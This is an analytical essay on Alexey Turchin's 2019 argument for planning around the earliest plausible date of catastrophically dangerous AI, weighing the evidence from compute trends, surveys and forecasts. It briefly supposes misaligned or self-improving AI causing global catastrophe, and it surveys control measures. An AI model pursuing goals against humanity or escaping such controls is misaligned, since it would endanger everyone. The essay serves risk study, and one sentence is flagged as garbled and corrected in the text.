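# Alexey Turchin's 2019 assessment of when catastrophically dangerous AI becomes plausible

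## What the article argues and how it defines dangerous AI

"Assessing the future plausibility of catastrophically dangerous AI" is a 2019 article by Alexey Turchin in the journal *Futures* about how soon an AI system could become powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. People who work on AI safety usually approach this question through forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. They tend to quote the median date, the year by which a forecast gives AGI a 50 percent chance of having arrived. When Turchin wrote, surveys of experts put that year between 2045 and the early 2060s. He argued that safety planning should instead start from the earliest plausible date, which he placed within one or two decades.

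Turchin works at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow. *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (proto.life, 2021) calls him a "Russian transhumanist"; transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. He based his case for an early date on trends in computing power and neural networks (programs that learn from examples), expert surveys, and extrapolations of long-run history. This evidence matters only if the earliest date is the right thing to look for, which requires a separate argument.

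### Four versions and their dates

The argument exists in four versions, only some of which give dates. The earliest is a draft on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Predictions of the Near-Term Global Catastrophic Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In its abstract, Turchin estimated that neural networks would reach roughly human-level performance around 2022–24 and said some form of superintelligent AI was possible before 2030. In the comments, he wondered about a catchier title, and a reader proposed "Catastrophically dangerous AI is plausible before 2030".

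Turchin next posted a preprint, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. Its abstract gives the range as 10–20 years, its conclusion gives it as "the coming decade", and most of the earliest dates in its summary table fall between 2021 and 2025. Reviewers for *Futures* then advised him to remove concrete predictions, because these might prompt states to pursue AI capabilities. He described this advice two years later in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021), which restored the dates and has a title one word away from the LessWrong reader's suggestion. He argued that the predictions no longer posed this risk, because states had already committed to AI and other people had published similar predictions.

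The reviewers' caution probably had little effect, because the LessWrong abstract, which included dates, was already public. Some of the numbers also appeared in the journal version. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, cite page 47 of that version for a 5 percent risk threshold and for a 5 percent chance of AGI within the next few years.

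### What makes an AI dangerous

In the preprint, Turchin defines "dangerous AI" as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. He introduced the term to avoid disputes about whether a system is truly general. A dangerous AI need not be an AGI. It might even fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because it lacks consciousness or some other human trait. Turchin thought such a lack could make it more dangerous.

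Turchin described three types of dangerous AI. One can act independently in the world, most likely on the internet, and does most human tasks better than people do. It would need a good model of the world and a command of language, so progress in those two areas gives a rough idea of how far off it is. Another type helps people with dangerous research, for instance in biotechnology, or makes existing military technology more effective. The type he considered most important can start improving itself. Each improvement would make the next one easier, and the process could accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". He saw a mild early form of this at Google, where AutoML software was already helping to design machine-learning systems.

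Turchin thought these abilities cluster around the human level. Most of the several dozen catastrophe scenarios he had catalogued elsewhere with David Denkenberger become serious only when AI can do most of what people do. He therefore proposed measuring the distance to dangerous AI by how much human work AI can perform. This measure is useful because nobody has to settle first what general intelligence or consciousness is.

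Measuring AI by the share of human work it can do works well for the independent agent but poorly for the research assistant. An AI could have enough skill in biology to help someone make a pathogen while being useless at most jobs. It would be dangerous by Turchin's own definition but would score very low on this measure.

The 2021 revision partly fixes this. Turchin separately defined AI that designs weapons of mass destruction as AI that speeds up their creation by several orders of magnitude. He also added a new type, a national state that combines mass surveillance and nuclear weapons with an AI-based system of government. He no longer treated self-improvement as a separate type, but as one of the things an independent agent might do.

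### From the median to the first 5 percent

Turchin argued for planning around the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI rather than the median. If researchers finish a workable theory of safe AI exactly at the median date for AGI, there is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives first. If AGI without such a theory is fatal, then, as Turchin put it, "we will be dead in 50 percent of cases". He compared this to a bridge, where the person responsible wants to know the earliest time it could collapse and has no use for the median.

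Turchin's 50 percent is the chance that humanity will be unprepared. It is also the chance of dying only on the assumption that any superintelligence whose goals do not match human ones threatens a global catastrophe. Turchin doubted this assumption in the same sentence that stated it, because an AI might gain little from killing people. For someone who thinks an unprepared humanity has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, his 50 percent becomes 10 percent. That risk is still terrible, and the argument for considering dates earlier than the median still holds.

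"Earliest possible" has no natural stopping point, because AGI could in principle arrive tomorrow. Turchin calculated the chance of that as 0.003 percent and noted that even this is too high by the standard of the physicist Adrian Kent. Since little can be done about AGI arriving tomorrow, he needed a cut-off. He proposed that precautions are due once the cumulative probability of powerful AI within a given period reaches 5 percent. He called this the "minimum acceptable level" of AI risk, although he meant the most risk that one should accept before acting.

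The figures come from a survey carried out in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They got 352 responses, from 21 percent of the people they contacted. The averaged forecast gave a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. Turchin read the early part of the curve as nearly a straight line that rises by 1.25 percentage points a year, and the rest is division and multiplication:

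- 1.25 percent ÷ 365 days ≈ 0.003 percent a day
- 5 percent ÷ 1.25 percent a year = 4 years
- 10 years × 1.25 percent a year = 12.5 percent

Counting from 2017, the threshold falls in 2021, and the 12.5 percent in 2027. (For 2030 the same line gives 16.25 percent. The preprint has "almost 15 percent" in one place and "around 16" in another.)

### How much the numbers can bear

Turchin expected some readers to dismiss the early part of the curve as noise, and argued that discarding it would be arbitrary. A more specific worry is that the forecast of "5 percent by 2021" depends a good deal on the shape of fitted curves. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which they gave a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and others for their probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. They asked no one about a 5 percent chance, or about a date four years off. They then fitted a smooth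 curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

The wording of the question also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked a subset of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, a question they regarded as logically similar. Their answers were far later, with a 10 percent chance in 20 years and a 50 percent chance in 122. A straight line to that 10 percent point crosses Turchin's threshold after ten years, around 2026. The change of wording therefore delays the earliest plausible date by more than the four years he had calculated.

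The 5 percent threshold is for the creation of powerful AI, and catastrophe is a further step. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 5 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines reached that level. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of roughly 1 in 400 that AI both arrives by that date and eventually turns out that badly. This estimate is crude, since early AI might well be more dangerous than late AI. Turchin assumed that human-level AI poses an existential risk from the moment it exists, though he added that it might take years to develop into a dangerous superintelligence. In the row for this survey, his summary table lists "+8 years?" for the catastrophe.

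The same gap weakens his comparison with nuclear war. He put the probability of nuclear war at around 1 percent a year and concluded that AI deserves a comparable level of prevention, but his 1.25 percent figure for AI is the probability that the technology arrives, not that it causes a disaster. His stronger point is that the annual risk from AI is growing, while analysts assume the nuclear risk is constant.

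Turchin suggested the 5 percent figure without deriving it, and the one authority he cites on acceptable risk supports a far stricter limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. He concluded that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require an annual risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10^-15, even if one places no value on future generations. Turchin simplifies this to the claim that even the smallest risk is unacceptable. Using the survey's numbers, 1.25 percent a year times 5 percent gives an annual risk about 600 billion times Kent's bound. Turchin could also have taken from Kent the procedural point that people should agree on acceptable limits before hazardous work begins, and that the discussion should include experts with no stake in the work.

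To derive a threshold, Turchin would have to weigh the harm of preparing too early against the harm of preparing too late, and he does not attempt this in the 2021 revision either. The revision's abstract ties the earliest date to the first 10 percent of the probability, while the body keeps the 5 percent rule. Turchin also wrote in the revision that some of his earliest predictions, for 2021–2022, had clearly proved untrue. That judgment is too harsh, because something with a 5 percent chance of happening by 2021 will fail to happen 19 times out of 20. A single year without it is therefore very little evidence about whether the date was sound.

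Early dates also matter only if early action helps, and Turchin warned that rushed measures may get in the way of slower efforts that do more for survival overall. For example, he expected a quick attempt to ban AI to fail and to damage long-term work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. He also cited a critic, Baumann, who put the chance of dangerous AI within a decade below 1 percent and considered talk of near-term risk misleading and itself dangerous. Someone who shares Baumann's probabilities would consider the threshold far off and would see no reason to hurry in the argument from the earliest date.

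### The objection to putting numbers on it

Bareis and two colleagues object to estimates of this kind. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found calculations of thresholds and probabilities throughout, with Turchin's 5 percent as one example. They argue that such figures make speculation seem objective, make the person offering them look like an expert who can calculate the future, and imply that action is needed. They would prefer descriptions with clearly stated limits, and scenarios tied to material facts such as chip supply, investment and the power of large technology companies.

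The "5 percent by 2021" estimate seems more precise than the survey answers can support, because its precision comes from the arithmetic.

(Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read: "As a criticism of '5 percent by 2021' this seems right: the precision comes from the arithmetic, and the survey answers underneath cannot support it.")

This objection is weaker against the argument as a whole. Bareis and colleagues report Turchin's assumption that human-level AI is an existential risk as soon as it exists, but omit the preprint's qualifier that the danger may take years to develop. Near the end of the preprint, Turchin also grants that it is hard to quantify the level at which people should worry, or the real distribution of dates. He uses a colour scale instead and places dangerous AI in the next decade at the "yellow level", meaning significant enough to deserve attention.

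The best reply to the objection follows that retreat by arguing that when the stakes are extreme, modest uncertainty is enough to justify caution, without a precise figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum essay, argues along these lines and asks readers to grant only a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. This argument still relies on a number. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, which uses the same premises, answered that the chance for any given decade is far below 1 percent until someone produces evidence to the contrary. The dispute therefore comes back to the evidence, as Bareis and colleagues want.

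### Later versions of the idea

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has twice proposed a rule similar to Turchin's. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Colbourn (2022) wanted forecasters to lead with the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and to treat that year as the deadline for solving alignment. Stefan Schubert questioned Colbourn's claim that a consensus was forming around 10 percent within ten years. Peter Wildeford asked what the effective altruism movement, the post's audience, should do differently if it accepted the rule. Colbourn answered that it should spend about 100 to 1,000 times more on the problem.

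In January 2026, *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) put the 10 percent date in that same year and gave it a new purpose, as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. Colbourn took the figure from an aggregate of public forecasts whose 80 percent range began in 2027, which leaves about a 10 percent chance of an earlier date.

The most useful reply under *AI Risk timelines* pointed out that one of the questions behind its forecasts doesn't require a system to do anything dangerous. The question counts a system as "weak AGI" if it passes a form of Turing test, does well on a language-puzzle test and on school mathematics, and learns an old video game. Colbourn conceded that his text had left out a step, and added that AGI would automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. He also maintained that a single system able to do all four things would be general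 enough to do much else. The commenter disagreed, since developers could train one network on just those tasks. Turchin's definition avoids this problem because it starts from the capacity for catastrophe. However, no survey he used had asked about dangerous AI in his sense, so he had to rely on dates given for something else. Another commenter on *AI Risk timelines* rejected its probabilities outright and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000.

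The philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around any single date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, his median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years away. Like Turchin, he wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting the later dates. By his estimates, a project that needs five years to pay off, such as a book or a new research field, loses only about a fifth of its expected value, because there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. This seems to me the main correction the 2019 argument needs.

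People can use the earliest date to decide what they must have ready in case dangerous AI arrives that soon, but not to decide how to divide their effort between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have put Turchin's idea into engineering practice without setting a probability threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They conclude that their approach must be "anytime", meaning that the company should be able to put the protections in place quickly whenever they become necessary. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way developers already train AI, and leave foundational research that might take many years outside the paper's scope. This is Turchin's inference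 with "plausible" in place of 5 percent, so the objection about false precision barely applies. This version also suits developers because it doesn't require them to stop building anything.

### Plan B

Turchin concluded that "plan A", building a robust theory of AI safety and applying it to the first AGI, would probably not be ready in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, estimated that the mathematics alone would take a decade. Turchin therefore listed the elements of a "plan B", which he called much less likely to work but better than nothing. They include international agreements to control AI, concentrating research in a few trusted centres with strict internal controls, and giving developers a simple version of safety theory that they could use straight away. Several national AIs might also hold one another in check, perhaps in a US–China "AI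 cold war". The plan also includes technical limits on what an AI can do and a global surveillance system run with narrow AI, which is strong in only one domain.

The list is more a set of options than a plan, and some of the options conflict. For example, a single breakthrough project that gathers the best minds and outperforms everyone else is hard to reconcile with a balance between rival powers. Such a project is also close to what the reviewers feared Turchin's dates would encourage. He even allowed that an early arrival of AI might be beneficial, because it seemed to him that only an advanced system of global control could prevent other disasters, such as the misuse of synthetic biology.

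Governments have acted on some of the guidance for developers. The European Commission set up working groups to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI and, as Bareis and colleagues recount, appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair one of them in 2024. In California, the governor vetoed a bill that year that would have created an oversight board and made safety testing mandatory. The most ambitious item, a binding agreement between the great powers, was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord explained why he thinks a ban on superintelligence and a US–China treaty on it are both possible.

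## Evidence from trends in computing power and neural networks

Turchin's first body of evidence is about hardware. In the preprint, he argued that once researchers have computers as fast as a human brain, they will probably find programs that do most of what a brain does. His reasons were that cheap graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, had set off the neural network boom in 2012, and that making networks larger improved performance more than clever design did. He also argued that engineers could eventually scan and simulate a brain even if nobody had another good idea. He considered hardware forecasts conservative because better algorithms could only bring the date forward.

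### How fast a brain computes

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine does per second. Turchin took his estimates of the brain's computing speed from Katja Grace, who also led the 2016 expert survey. The estimates she collected range from 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so the highest is about 300 billion times the lowest. She put the median at roughly 1–30×10^16. Because Turchin had rejected planning around medians, he said he would use the first 10 percent of the distribution, and he arrived at 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10 petaflops.

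But 10^16 is the bottom of Grace's range for the median, so the lowest tenth of the estimates must lie below it. If the estimates between the lowest one and the median are spaced evenly by order of magnitude, the 10 percent point is near 10^14, a hundred times lower. Turchin's threshold is therefore less cautious than his own rule requires, and correcting it would make his date earlier.

The mistake hardly mattered in practice, because computers had already passed 10^16 FLOP/s. The American supercomputer Summit ran at 2×10^17 FLOP/s in 2018, and at 3×10^18 on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Five of Nvidia's DGX-2 machines, which together cost 2 million dollars, reached 10^16 on the same arithmetic. Turchin concluded that hardware no longer prevented a large company from building human-level AI, and that the main thing still missing was better algorithms.

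Turchin concluded too much from his threshold of 10^16 FLOP/s, because the speed needed to run a mind differs from the amount of computing needed to train one. He saw part of the problem and wrote that even a correct model of a human mind would need "extensive education", but he didn't work out how much computing this would take. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s for a year does about 3×10^23 operations, almost exactly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. (The usual rule is six operations per parameter, or adjustable number in the network, for each word fragment of training text, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives about 3×10^23.) GPT-3 wrote fluent text but could not do most people's jobs.

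Children learn for much longer than a year. Elsewhere in the preprint, Turchin estimated a child's experience at 100,000 hours, which at 10^16 FLOP/s comes to 3.6×10^24 operations, or about 11 times GPT-3's training. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations, well over 100 times the figure for a child. Grok 4 couldn't do most human work either. Perhaps the brain is much faster than 10^16 FLOP/s, or perhaps it learns far more from each operation than current networks do. An undiscovered algorithm might still need no more than Turchin's threshold, but passing the threshold is very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

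### How computing grew after 2018

Turchin also relied on the growth in available computing. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. That is roughly tenfold a year, and Turchin thought it could continue for at least five more years. He contrasted this with a much slower trend reported by Grace, in which the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. He thought the price trend left out most of what mattered, since AI developers were also spending more, linking more chips together, and switching to chips designed for neural networks.

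The growth continued at a slower pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. OpenAI's trend would have produced a roughly 800,000-fold increase over the same period, although the comparison is rough because the two series select models differently.

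Turchin was right about the causes. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together these imply growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to what Epoch AI measured. Chips improved faster than Grace's figure, which works out at 15 to 26 percent a year, but higher spending accounted for most of the growth. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the site has around 150,000 times the computing speed that Turchin took as his threshold.

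Turchin's forecast for brain-like chips did not come true. These "neuromorphic" chips imitate neurons that communicate in short pulses, and Turchin suggested, with a question mark, that their era might begin in 2019. IBM had gone from 256 artificial neurons to 64 million in six years and projected ten billion by 2020. Turchin extrapolated this trend to 100 billion, the number in a human brain, by 2021. He dropped this forecast from the 2021 revision. Developers instead got their extra computing power from enormous numbers of GPUs and similar chips.

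### Forecasts from the networks themselves

Turchin made several other forecasts by extending trends in the size and performance of neural networks.

| Measure | Trend he used | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test | Halving every 1.3 years | Human level already passed in 2015 | 1.2 percent in 2020, then no new record by autumn 2021 |
| English–French translation score | 37 in 2014, 41 in 2017 | Human level (50) by 2023 | 46 in 2021, slightly behind schedule |
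| Parameters in the best networks | 100-fold in five years | 100 trillion around 2024 | 405 and 671 billion in two leading open models of 2024 |
| Images in a training set | Doubling every eight months | 10 billion by 2021–2022 | 10 billion in 2022 |

The ImageNet trend was real but less regular than the table suggests. In the 2021 revision, Turchin gives record error rates of 7.8 percent for 2015 and 1.2 percent for 2020, so the rate halved about every 1.9 years. He also lists 3.8 percent for 2017, while a passage he kept from the preprint gives 1.5 percent for the same year. The translation forecast uses BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's wording matches human translations. Extending the trend line through his 2021 figure gives a score of 50 in 2024 or 2025, but he left the forecast date at 2023. Success on tests like these was weak evidence of general ability, since a network that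 beat people at labelling photographs in 2015 could do nothing else.

Turchin estimated the size of a "human dataset", the visual experience of a childhood, by converting 100,000 hours into video at 30 frames a second, which gives about 10 billion images. He equated 100,000 hours with 12 years, which counts hours of sleep. He also extrapolated from a Google study of image recognition that performance would be near perfect at 100 billion images. He called the two numbers "surprisingly similar", although they differ by a factor of ten. In 2022 Google researchers assembled a set of 10 billion captioned web images, which matched his forecast of size almost exactly, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

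The forecast of 100 trillion parameters mattered more to his case, because he treated a parameter as roughly equivalent to a synapse, a connection between brain cells, and the brain has 100–500 trillion synapses. He revisited the forecast after GPT-3. Language models would reach 100 trillion parameters in 2024 if they kept growing tenfold a year, while image-recognition networks, which had grown much more slowly, would get there in the mid-2030s. But even his language-model data showed growth slowing, as the record parameter count only tripled between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion, in October 2021. At that pace, language models would reach 100 trillion in about 2028.

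Developers found better uses for their computing than adding parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the largest language models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. By the rule of six operations, a network of Turchin's size would be wasteful. If it used all 100 trillion of its parameters on every word fragment, it could have read less than a trillion fragments with all the computing used to train Grok 4, only about three times as many as GPT-3 read. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

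GPT-3 also changed Turchin's mind about what was holding AI back. He took it as proof that powerful general-purpose AI was possible, and wrote that such models were very close to AGI but would need additions such as a larger memory or vision. He also warned that training very large networks could become too expensive. He reported a calculation by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern that human-level performance would take 2.2 million times more computation, which would be available by 2027 if the 2018 trend continued. Gwern thought this a little unlikely. Turchin put the cost at more than a trillion dollars at 2021 prices, and expected it to be affordable only in the 2030s.

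Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's computation, far less than 2.2 million times. If human-level performance required that much, today's models should be far weaker than they are. Turchin's correction was probably too pessimistic, because it held training methods fixed while computation grew. A 2021 forecast by Matthew Barnett, which Turchin also cited, has held up better. Barnett used the predictability of text to estimate that a human-level language model would appear in the mid-2020s.

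### Thorstad's case for a slowdown

The best argument against extending these curves comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so he isn't disputing Turchin's forecast, but his reasons for expecting growth to slow would also apply to Turchin's curves.

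Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going by adding people and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable. Physical limits also make further progress harder, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms wide. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers applied exponentially more computing power but got roughly linear gains.

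Bareis and colleagues present Thorstad as a rare exception in a literature that ignores chips, investment and other material limits. This is unfair to Turchin, at least in the preprint. He spent much of it on chip manufacturing and budgets, and expected transistors to stop shrinking in the 2020s as they reached physical limits. He could also accept the point about linear gains, because he described the same pattern when he wrote that network performance grows with the logarithm of size and data. But the arguments Thorstad criticises require growth to continue far beyond human ability, while Turchin's requires it only to get near that level. Linear gains are enough for that if the exponential spending lasts.

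Computing power has kept growing exponentially so far, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's capability index, meanwhile, has risen linearly since 2024, as Thorstad would expect, although the people who design such an index partly choose its scale. AI has still become much more capable in those two years.

Thorstad may be right about the next few years, however. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant. The top developers' computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest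 work*. Developers can't keep increasing their share once they hold most of the supply. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that around 2027 they will reach their economic limit of about nine months.

Money is the tightest constraint. Turchin relied on OpenAI's observation that the world spent about a trillion dollars on computer hardware, which left room for AI budgets to grow 100- to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is now approaching a trillion dollars a year, so most of that room is gone. If AI gets much better after 2027, more of the improvement will have to come from better algorithms or a much larger chip industry.

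### How much human work AI can do in late 2026

Turchin judged how close dangerous AI was by how much human work AI could do. In mathematics, AI can now do things that very few people can. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the model's launch that AGI was here.

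The same systems do worse at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they use for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent. When a colleague had tried to automate his own job the previous February, AI had failed every task.

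Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on Epoch AI's work in November, and none met the standard for an employee either, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own capability index. The earlier score of 65 percent does not mean that a model can replace 65 percent of an employee, because someone still has to find and fix what is missing. Epoch AI is a small research organisation with demanding work, so its tasks are probably harder than those in a typical office job.

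A test with a different design had similar results earlier in the year. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks drawn from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files to search. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of them. The scoring is harsh because every detail must be right, and Anthropic has released better models since. Models do better on shorter computer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating ordinary software, taking about 40 minutes per task.

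AI doesn't yet do most human work. Much of that work is physical or depends on dealing with people, and even in desk work AI often needs a person to finish the job. AI is closer to matching people at purely intellectual tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His assessment seems about right for late 2026, though his definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

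In the 2021 revision, Turchin thought self-driving cars were the most direct path to near-human AI, and his test for a robot's brain was whether it could make breakfast. He also considered that human-level AI might work in completely non-human ways, and so be far better than people in some areas and worse in others. His example was an AI "better in math, but worse in common sense logic". He thought such an AI would be dangerous because its mistakes would be unlike human ones and therefore hard to predict.

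## Evidence from expert surveys, long-run history and our place in time

In addition to hardware trends, Turchin collected expert surveys, extended long-run historical trends, and reasoned from the point in time at which people today happen to be observing AI research. If these methods were independent and pointed to the same years as the hardware trends, the agreement would be strong evidence.

### What experts expected before 2019

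Turchin took his 5 percent date of 2021 from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. He also cites four other surveys. He reports that a 2007 poll by Klein had a median between 2030 and 2050, with 7 percent of the probability before 2020. In 2009 Baum and Goertzel asked about AI that could do Nobel-level science, and their respondents gave it a 10 percent chance by 2020 and a 50 percent chance by 2045. For a 2012–2013 survey, Turchin gives a median of 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a less exact date, with even odds around 2040–2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

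Turchin concluded that the surveys agree on a median date between 2045 and 2061 and on a probability of several percent by about 2020. The medians vary more than that, since Klein's range starts in 2030. Turchin also saw the medians drifting later and suggested that experts were reacting to a decade without AGI. But the surveys asked about different things, and doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a harder test than doing excellent science.

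The fourth poll took place at a 2018 conference in Prague on human-level AI, where 37 percent of respondents expected "human-like" AI within five to ten years. This figure doesn't measure how confident each respondent was. People who think human-level AI is near are also more likely to attend such a conference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of selection as a known weakness of expert surveys. Turchin dropped the poll from the 2021 revision and added the forecasting site Metaculus, which then put the chance of AI arriving before 2031 at 25 percent.

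Individual researchers disagreed even more. Turchin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who in 2018 put the chance of human labour being obsolete within ten years at around 15 percent. In October of that year, Tobias Baumann put the chance of dangerous AI within ten years at less than 1 percent, a period that does not end until October 2028.

### How the forecasts moved

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers from the 2023 round. These are the combined forecasts for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

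| Survey | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The median date by which experts expected AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date by which they saw a 10 percent chance of AI, which is the one that matters for Turchin's argument, was two years later in 2023 than in 2016. So although experts had come to expect AI much sooner, their forecasts did not suggest that he had set his earliest date too late.

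The wording of the questions still affected the answers, as it had in 2016. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Asking about the automation of all occupations moved the 10 percent date from 2027 to 2037.

Since then, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Nearly everyone's predictions about mathematics were wrong. According to Todd, the median respondent in the 2024 round of AI Impacts'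 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better on the economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His scoring therefore shows that people underestimated how fast AI would improve at hard, well-defined problems, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can cause a catastrophe.

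The largest recent change in forecasts came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems would probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

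Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 percent.

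I would not put much weight on a forecast that moves this far in three months when the change is due largely to one uncertain estimate. Toby Ord's median is still 2038. But some serious forecasters now place their median before 2030, a period to which Turchin assigned only a few percent probability.

### Curves that reach infinity

Turchin's historical argument depends on hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Infinitely many hyperbolic doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

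The best-known example is about population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the growth of the previous two millennia and got infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Turchin cites an explanation by Andrey Korotayev in which more people produce more inventions, and inventions allow the Earth to support more people. In its simplest form, population N grows at a rate proportional to its own square:

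dN/dt = kN², which gives N = 1 / (k(T − t)), where T is the date of infinity.

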